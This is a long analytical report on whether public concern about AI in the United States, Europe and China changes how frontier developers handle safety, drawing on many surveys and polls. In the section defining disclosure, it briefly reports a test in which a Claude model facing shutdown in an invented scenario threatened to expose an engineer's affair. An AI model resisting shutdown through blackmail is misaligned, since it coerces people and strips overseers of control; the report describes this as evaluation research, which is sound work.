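# Does Public Concern About AI Change How Frontier Developers Handle Safety? The United States, Europe and China Compared

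## How public concern could reach an AI developer

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) differs widely between countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (Stanford HAI, 2023) cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Americans have stayed wary since. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned.

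Nobody has yet shown that public concern changes what AI companies do. If a more worried public makes companies more careful, American developers should be more cautious than Chinese ones. But differences in law, funding and model strength could produce the same result. Telling these explanations apart requires an account of how public concern could change a company's decisions, and of what else could have changed them.

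### What counts as concern and what counts as conduct

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States or Alibaba in China. Public concern about these models has two parts, which people often confuse. Risk perception is how likely and how serious people think the harms of AI are, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. Salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, defines it as an issue's rank among the problems people think are important.

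Many people can be concerned about AI without it becoming a leading election issue. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A month later, before the midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

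Safety conduct is what a developer does about safety, and it also has parts that can change separately. One part is safety investment, the staff, computing power, money and time a developer gives to finding and reducing the dangers of its models. Outsiders seldom see the budgets, so they rely on indirect evidence such as published research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count leaves out unpublished research. It also includes 31 papers on training models with human feedback, which a company might fund even if nobody feared AI, because the technique makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer.

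Disclosure is what a developer publishes about risks, tests, incidents and its own safety rules. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published results from a test in which its Claude Opus model faced shutdown in an invented scenario and frequently threatened to expose an engineer's affair. A developer's safety rules are called a safety framework when they state which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds.

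A release decision is the choice to launch, delay, restrict, change or withdraw a model. Anthropic made one in spring 2026 when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company thought the model was "too powerful to share with the general public," according to a quotation in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

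### From worry to conduct

Widespread concern that AI is dangerous can change a developer's safety conduct only if people express it, whether by answering polls, voting or canceling subscriptions. A person or institution with power over the developer then has to notice the concern and increase the penalties for carelessness or the rewards for care. Finally, the developer has to respond with substantive changes, such as more testing or a later launch, rather than a new advertising campaign.

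Even strong public concern guarantees little effect on a developer, because it has to get through all four of those steps. If each step had a 70% chance of success (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, concern would get through all four only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Real steps are not independent, though, and a bad enough accident might carry concern through all of them in a week.

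Public concern can fail to reach an AI developer at the first step, when people express it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, point out that what people think about something, how they feel about it and how they act are different things. Someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens her may use a chatbot all day. Others may hide their worry or enthusiasm because the honest answer seems risky or improper, which social scientists call preference falsification. People may also voice a concern about something other than the safety of AI models. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of midterm voters opposed new data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on, in their own communities. A company can meet that objection by building elsewhere, without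 testing its models more carefully.

*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staffers, found that only 6% put AI or data centers among the three issues they expected to matter most to midterm voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Members of Congress whose staff hold this view have little electoral reason to take on a developer, even if their constituents express concern about AI in Quinnipiac's polls.

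A developer that feels public pressure may respond by publishing less about safety problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's disclosure of the blackmail result drew a backlash on social media, and that some critics said such findings make users distrust the model and the company. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it would be prudent to publish less.

Public concern can reach a developer through three channels, which enter the chain at different points. One is electoral pressure, in which votes, or the expectation of votes, influence officials who can regulate or sue. This channel enters the chain when officials notice the concern. It can work even without a law, as long as the company believes one might be passed, but it is weak when AI is a low priority for voters.

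Under state-managed opinion, as in China, the state limits what people may say, monitors what they feel and decides which concerns to act on. Officials may learn of a concern that no newspaper could print. They may then act on it quickly, or suppress it because they want the industry to grow.

Public concern can also reach a developer through its market reputation, without government action. Customers, investors and employees reward or punish a developer for how they see it behave, and often the people who are concerned can act themselves, as when an engineer resigns. This channel fails when people cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which more than three in four did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with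 AI, although Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company. About 70% distrusted the heads of OpenAI and Meta. If those answers carry over into what people buy, Anthropic gains no commercial advantage among young Americans from its extra care. Developers may also lack a financial reason to invest enough in safety. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model of the industry and finds that a developer selling its AI model to other businesses may spend too little on safety because those businesses keep part of the benefit. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

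Each of these channels can work across borders. A European voter can put pressure on an American company as a customer, or through the rules Europe sets for companies that sell there, despite having no say over Californian law.

### What else could explain careful conduct

Founders and staff may themselves believe that AI is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their analysis, partly because it is unclear how founders' beliefs affect the choice of research projects, and partly because rising financial stakes may weaken those beliefs. Expert opinion also favors safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Developers hire these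 experts, and their researchers want the experts' respect, so a company might follow expert opinion while ignoring everyone else's.

Incidents and test results can also change a developer's mind directly. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, a reason that doesn't depend on public concern. Liability gives a company reason to prevent any harm it might have to pay for, even if the public isn't concerned about that harm.

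Competition mostly works against public pressure for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and that countries face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Competition also makes the public's influence harder to detect. If public concern pushes a company toward caution while a competitor's launch pushes it toward haste, the company's conduct may not change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the public had no effect.

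Public opinion can also influence the factors behind these explanations, since worried citizens sit on juries and some take jobs at AI companies. A claim of public influence still has to explain something that the other explanations do not.

Developers or governments can also shape public opinion instead of responding to it, which is reverse causation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about more immediate harms. Developers also address the public directly. Anthropic ran a television advertisement with a burning house, rows of tombstones and a voice asking whether AI can be trusted.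 Fortune (2026) judged that the main idea a general audience remembered was that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing on a dystopia. So if Americans are anxious about AI and American developers talk a great deal about safety, the talk may have come first.

### Restraint or noise

Some people who want slower AI development think public dislike of AI already holds companies back, or could. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on an online forum, names three mechanisms, the first two of which are cultural permission and corporate lip-service. Cultural permission means that whistleblowers and critical journalists find it easier to speak when the audience is friendly. Corporate lip-service means that companies say what the public wants to hear. Such statements are easy to make, but activists, investors and regulators can then hold the companies to them. The essay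 compares this to ExxonMobil, which published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of resistance and sustained pressure from investors.

The last mechanism, friction in politics, does not depend on any law passing. A company that knows AI is unpopular will infer a "latent regulatory risk" that some attorney general or state senator in a precarious seat may decide to campaign against AI, and any misstep makes that more likely. The company might then devote more resources to safety, "or at least to PR." An interviewee of the podcaster Robert Wiblin similarly says that companies would want to know how the public receives their product because of a possible "techlash."

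One objection from skeptics is that public opinion on AI is too weak to matter. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, another forum essay, argues that most concrete AI policy before it was written, such as a US executive order and export controls, seemed independent of what voters thought, and that officials handle risks like biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand. Public opinion also gives legislators little guidance. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, find broad support for regulation alongside distrust of both the companies and the governments that would have to carry it out.

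The other complaint is that public opinion becomes strong but pushes policy in the wrong direction. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its politics follow the economy and the general mood rather than the merits of the policy, and politicians attach AI to disputes they were already having. He also thinks people with money can steer the process, since politicians often make issues prominent and political spending affects which ones they raise.

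Both camps think the public is better at stopping things than at designing them. Leicht's example is that a muddled coalition was enough to defeat proposed moratoria that would have barred American states from regulating AI. The camps disagree about how a company responds when it fears a punishment it cannot predict. If punishment mostly follows real accidents, companies can avoid it by spending on safety, so latent regulatory risk should make models safer. But if it follows public anger over unrelated matters such as grocery prices, as Leicht's argument suggests, safety work offers little protection and a sensible company hires lobbyists instead.

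### Telling influence from coincidence

Timing is the easiest check on whether public concern influenced a decision. If a developer postpones a launch in March and the polls shift in May, the shift did not cause the delay. A poll that comes before a decision is only weak evidence of influence, because Americans have been uneasy about AI for years and nearly every decision follows some alarming poll. Companies can also act on a backlash they expect, so public concern can influence a decision made before the polls change.

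Stronger evidence would be a documented link, such as a memo, testimony, or a law that officials passed under pressure from voters and that a developer then obeyed. The closest to a general statement of such a link comes from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that surveyed the dangers of advanced AI for the US State Department in 2023. Researchers at large American technology companies suggested to it that concerns over public sentiment, and particularly over government reactions, heavily influenced their employers' decisions to release new models or invest more in their safety. The emphasis on government fits electoral pressure better than market reputation. The testimony is anonymous and three years old, and nobody can check it against a particular decision. Pressure also may not improve conduct, since some of the people who spoke to Gladstone AI feared that company lawyers were keeping catastrophic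 risks out of research papers.

Comparing companies that face the same public helps to separate the effect of public opinion from other influences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all face American opinion, so it cannot by itself explain differences in their behavior. But some are more exposed to it than others. If concern rises and the developer that depends most on consumers changes its conduct more than one that sells mainly to businesses, public opinion becomes a more likely explanation than the founders' influence.

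Finally, showing that public concern changed a decision requires a comparison with a similar decision made without that concern. Two similar developers in different countries might provide one, though they will differ in much besides their publics. Comparing one company's release of the same model in two places removes many of those differences. If the company launches the model in the United States but holds it back in Europe, its founders, staff and test results are the same in both cases, so European law is the likely cause. Researchers would still have to show that concern among European voters contributed to the law.

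## What surveys find about AI risk in different countries

The common view that Americans are anxious about AI while Chinese people are hopeful is based on relatively few surveys. Pew Research Center, which interviews people by phone or face to face in most countries, ran a 25-country survey on AI in 2025 but did not include China. The surveys that include China mostly recruit people online, and they ask about AI products more often than about AI's dangers.

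### Which publics worry most

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

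In Europe, the share who were mainly concerned ranged from 29% in Germany to 47% in Greece, with France at 35% and Britain at 39%. India's share was only 19%, but that may not mean Indians are calm about AI, because about a quarter gave no answer and only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI.

Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, but it also left out China. According to GZERO Media (2026), Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic.

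The best-known figures on China come from the polling company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results of Ipsos's 2025 survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across all countries, 59% agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products and services make them nervous. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose nine percentage points from 78% in 2022, which would put it near 87% in 2025. Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data separately, and they may not appear in its own published reports.

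Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a newer survey of 32 countries, found almost equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI overall. Ipsos thinks attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023. Some national polls have shown larger shifts. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

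The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about their trust in AI at work, meaning whether they rely on its output and feel comfortable giving it information. Stanford HAI reports that trust was high in China, India and Nigeria, and mostly between 40% and 48% in North America and Europe. Online samples in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people, but the researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education.

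Only GlobeScan, another polling company, asked people in both the United States and China directly about danger. In July and August 2025, it asked 31,960 people in 33 markets how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports that 40% of Gen Z respondents in the United States answered "very serious," against 13% in China. But the figure was also 13% in Italy and 12% in Japan, so low concern among young people is not limited to one-party states.

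### The American trend

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021. The table shows the results from its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
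| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. So Americans as a whole are about as worried as they were three years ago. If a developer became more careful in 2025, it wasn't following a rise in general worry, though it could have been responding late to the 2023 jump.

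Young adults are the exception, as the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 30% to 47% since 2023 in Gallup's surveys, and Pew's figures are consistent with this. Younger people are also more likely to use the industry's products. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

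Opinion on the pace of AI barely changed during 2026. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults in that Pew survey said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults in a late September AP-NORC poll said "too quickly". Views on regulation were also steady. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) shows that 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so in June and July, a difference within the margin of error.

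Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as two years earlier, in 2024. Over that period, the share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Confidence in the government to regulate AI changed more. The share with little or none rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, which suggests that many people's answers depended partly on who was president.

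Groups that campaign on AI risk find large majorities in favor of strict rules. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Pollsters with no cause to promote get similar answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority supported stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

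### What people are afraid of

Most of these polls ask about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center instead asked about AI's effects on 13 areas over the next ten years. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news (51%). Medical research was the only area in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. The list did not include loss of human control or extinction. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar order from a Fox News poll in April, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

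One way to tell which fears bear on frontier safety is to ask whether more thorough testing before launch would reduce the harm. Testing would do little to protect jobs, since a well-tested model can replace a clerk at least as easily as a poorly tested one. Privacy depends more on what data a company collects and keeps. Children's safety is a mixed case because a developer can test how its chatbot answers a distressed teenager, but those tests don't show whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

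Objections to data centers are mostly about utilities. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed mostly the same people twice, about four months apart, and found that the share opposing new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Growing opposition to data centers is therefore poor evidence that people are becoming more afraid of AI itself.

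Frontier developers can test for misuse and for loss of control, and Americans worry about both when pollsters raise them. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Labow reports a poll in which about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

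### Believing in a danger without ranking it

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

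*From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern.

Public First's survey, which asked about the next five years, seems to contradict this. Just over a third of its respondents put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security, GZERO Media reports. But someone can consider AI one of the big problems of the coming years and still vote on grocery prices this fall. The narrower question is the better guide to electoral pressure, and its results match Gallup's finding before the midterms that the economy led voters' priorities.

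A low-salience issue can abruptly become important to voters. Jain compares AI to *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the court did it. A politician or developer who looks only at the 6% may be underestimating the risk.

### How wording changes the answer

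Adding a middle option to a poll question can shrink the majority that sees AI as harmful. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives, and 53% chose harm while 34% chose good. Gallup asked about AI's effect in general and also let people answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good. Just over half chose that answer, while 39% chose harm and 9% chose good. Part of the difference may come from asking about daily life rather than society. Still, the share choosing harm was 14 points lower in Gallup's poll and the share choosing good was 25 points lower, so the middle option seems to have attracted more optimists than pessimists.

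The same thing happens with questions about society. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) cites an October poll in which 57% answered "bad" and 42% "good." When Gottfried and colleagues also offered "equally positive and negative" and "not sure," 40% expected AI to have a negative effect over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one.

Survey results on trust are no more stable. Poushter and colleagues report that 47% of Americans distrusted their country to regulate AI effectively in March 2025. When Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government", 62% had little or none in 2024 and 67% in 2026. The 2025 figure is probably lower because people think better of their country than of its government, rather than because opinion changed between surveys.

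The ranking of countries also changes with the wording of the question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The next table compares each country's average with the answers to Pew's question about concern and GlobeScan's question about danger, all from 2025.

| Country | More concerned than excited (all adults) | Dangers "very serious" (Gen Z) | AI requires regulation (average, 1–7) |
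|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% | 5.40 |
| Italy | 50% | 13% | not surveyed |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% | 5.28 |
| Britain | 39% | 30% | 5.54 |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% | 5.07 |
| Germany | 29% | 24% | 5.30 |
| India | 19% | 40% | 4.77 |
| China | not surveyed | 13% | 5.59 |

Italy is tied for first place on Pew's question and close to last on GlobeScan's, while India is near the bottom on Pew's and near the top on GlobeScan's. Age explains some of this difference, since GlobeScan's figures cover only young people. The questions also measure different things. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so an Indian student who is excited about AI but also thinks its dangers are very serious might not count as mainly concerned in Pew's survey, though she would count as worried in GlobeScan's.

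China's rank depends even more on the question asked. Its public looks relaxed because it ranks near the top on Ipsos's question about benefits, is less nervous than average, and reports high trust in the KPMG survey. Yet of the seven publics that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the Chinese agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. This may partly reflect a habit of giving high scores, because Chinese respondents also rated every specific proposal in the study higher than people elsewhere did.

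A nurse could say, without contradicting herself, that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, that they make her nervous, that she trusts the one she uses at work, and that the government should regulate AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 59% agreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 52% were nervous. Those shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have held both views.

The relevant survey question therefore depends on the channel. Trust in AI products matters for market reputation, and support for regulation matters for the two channels that run through officials. The Chinese answers suggest that the public would put little pressure on developers as customers but would welcome strict rules.

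### When safety competes with innovation

Respondents can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, so Lundgren and Tallberg also made them choose between proposals. In December 2025, they showed nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

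A computer combined these features at random. The effect of a feature is therefore the difference between how often people chose proposals that had it and how often they chose proposals that had the alternative, an approach that researchers call a conjoint experiment. For safety, the effect was:

P(chosen | safety) − P(chosen | innovation) ≈ 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12

The 12-percentage-point difference understates the preference for safety over innovation, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective and people could not choose between the two. Judging from these figures, people chose safety in about 60% of the remaining pairs. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were about a quarter as strong.

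The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), meaning that a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if the Chinese public had no preference. The result was significant without the survey weights, so it is better read as a weak preference for safety than as none. Chinese respondents cared more about who writes the rules, and they favored government authority more strongly than any other public in the study.

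People who saw AI as risky and unpredictable chose safety more often than those who did not. This suggests that concern leads to demand for safety-minded rules, which is one step by which it could change developers' conduct. Among respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these. Legislators and AI executives mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public wants if they judge by their friends' views.

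Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans, and that the European Union's approach fits best. If Americans have wanted more safety than their government provides, electoral pressure on this question has been weak so far. The experiment is less informative about frontier developers, because the researchers did not ask participants whether a company should delay a powerful model.

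### Whether warnings of catastrophe move people

Some advocates think the public would pay more attention to AI risk if campaigners stopped talking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argued in November 2025 that years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilize the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout this period. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that involved chatbots.

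The paper's main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message persuades no one or just fewer people than the others. It also doesn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or called a representative. The top-ranked theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

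Several polls suggest that warnings about rogue AI agents in September 2026 reached the public. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious that month. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reported that around 60% of people in earlier polls worried about losing control of AI, though those polls asked different questions.

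Other measures hardly changed. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do "more harm than good", slightly above the 53% in September. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in September as in February. The warnings most likely drew attention to a danger many people already believed in, without making them more hostile to AI in general or making AI matter more to their vote than the cost of living. A panel like Annenberg's, which surveys mostly the same people each time, could test this by asking them to rank AI against prices and healthcare before and after the next alarm.

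## What Chinese surveys measure and how far to trust them

Surveys fielded only in China cover more topics than the international polls. Their respondents are hopeful about AI, anxious about their jobs and strongly in favor of government control. It is harder to know whether their answers are sincere. Respondents may still act in a crisis on fears they hid from interviewers, but they can't press anyone to prevent a danger they have never heard of.

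### Surveys fielded in China

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, surveyed urban internet users about AI in July 2019 and July 2023. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compared the 4,000 responses from the first wave with 5,000 from the second. The academy chose 20 cities to represent 287 and used quotas to match the sample to official population figures. It scored agreement on a 100-point scale, so a score of 60 shows how strongly people agreed, not what percentage of them did.

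Optimism about AI fell between the two survey waves, and agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. Anxiety about failing to keep up with technology also rose, and it was highest among people over 35 and those without a degree. American concern jumped at about the same time, between 2022 and 2023, so Chinese and American opinion seem to have moved in the same direction from different starting points.

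The survey with the most questions about catastrophe covered only students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students. Of those surveyed, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm for society and 7.5% disagreed, while 85.3% supported government regulation and 6% opposed it.

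Corvino and Li borrowed several questions from American polls, which allows a rough comparison between elite Chinese students and ordinary American adults. The American figures below come from the research group Rethink Priorities, except the last, which is from YouGov.

| View | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% |
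| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |
| AI will, or probably will, become smarter than people | 50% | 67% |
| AI could threaten, or is likely to cause, human extinction | 17% | 44% |

The students were much less alarmed about extinction than the Americans and less keen on a pause. The two groups were close on everyday worry, with about 31% of the students concerned, compared with at most 28% of the Americans. Many of the other students gave a neutral answer.

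The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, found a similar reluctance to slow down. According to Corvino and Li, 27.4% of its Chinese respondents supported a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one of these options, about a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35%. But 90.81% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services. Corvino and Li don't give the sample size or recruitment method, so this survey deserves less weight than their own survey.

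The best sample comes from the Chinese Social Mentality Survey, whose interviewers visited homes across 31 provinces and regions between October 2024 and February 2025. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on its 10,294 valid responses. On scales from 1 to 7, respondents rated AI's benefits at 4.97 on average and its risks at 4.50, both above the midpoint. They were more willing to accept household robots (5.66) than virtual companions (3.96).

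People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more willing to accept the technology. The correlation was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it remained positive after the researchers accounted for how much people knew about AI. The researchers call this combination of openness and alertness "vigilant trust." If it is typical, Chinese developers have little reason to expect worried people to stop using their products, so market reputation is a weak way for public concern to influence developers there.

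Fear of losing a job to AI is about as common in China as in the United States. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 47% of 1,000 Chinese internet users feared this in June 2025, compared with 45% of 2,500 Americans that March. A larger online survey by Fudan University and Tencent, which builds AI models, drew 27,115 valid responses in April and July 2026, according to Quasa's *调查：人们更怕会用AI的人，焦虑相差7.7个百分点* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. Of the 6,691 people who answered in both months, 54.3% were uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job.

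### Why optimists want regulation

Support for AI regulation is strong in China, and most Americans want it too. China is unusual in that many supporters of regulation are also optimistic about AI. Corvino and Li note that in other countries, people who are hopeful about AI tend to want less regulation.

Perhaps Chinese people are optimistic because they expect the state to keep AI under control. In *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026), some parents said they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. *Beyond Risk Reduction* offers a related explanation called risk compensation, in which people may take more risks with an activity if they believe someone has made it safer. Such optimism would be fragile, because an obvious failure by regulators would remove the reason for it.

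People may also mean different things by regulation. In the Center for Long-Term AI's survey, support for mandatory rules was more than three times as high as support for halting the most powerful systems. A student could want the police to pursue deepfake fraud and also want China to build the world's best models.

The students may instead have given the politically safe answer. Corvino and Li acknowledge that their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States had political implications, and that the answers matched what the government prefers. It would help to ask students whether the government should regulate food delivery or private tutoring. If around 85% also said yes to that, the AI result would reflect attitudes to government more than attitudes to AI.

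Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Their Chinese respondents preferred government rules to company rules even when they had to choose between two proposals, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain the preference. But choosing the government is also the safe answer in a forced choice, so respondents may still have chosen it out of caution.

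### Whose opinions the samples miss

Most of these surveys recruited people online, which leaves out many villagers, older people and people with little schooling. This could make the country look either more or less worried than it is. In the academy's 2023 survey, less educated people were more worried about falling behind, so online panels could understate worry. But the sociologist Zhuang Jiachi reports that in the Tencent–Fudan survey, skilled AI users scored 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety and beginners 60.5 (庄 2026, *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器*), so online panels could also overstate it.

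Household interviews reach people whom online panels miss, but those people may still have no opinion about AI. *Beyond Risk Reduction* dropped everyone who answered "do not know" to key questions, which cut the sample by 36%, from 10,294 to 6,617. Of those who remained, 89.5% had at least a high school education, well above the national share. The average ratings of benefits and risks therefore describe people who know enough about AI to rate it. A large part of the country may have no settled view for officials or companies to respond to.

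### Whether people admit what they think

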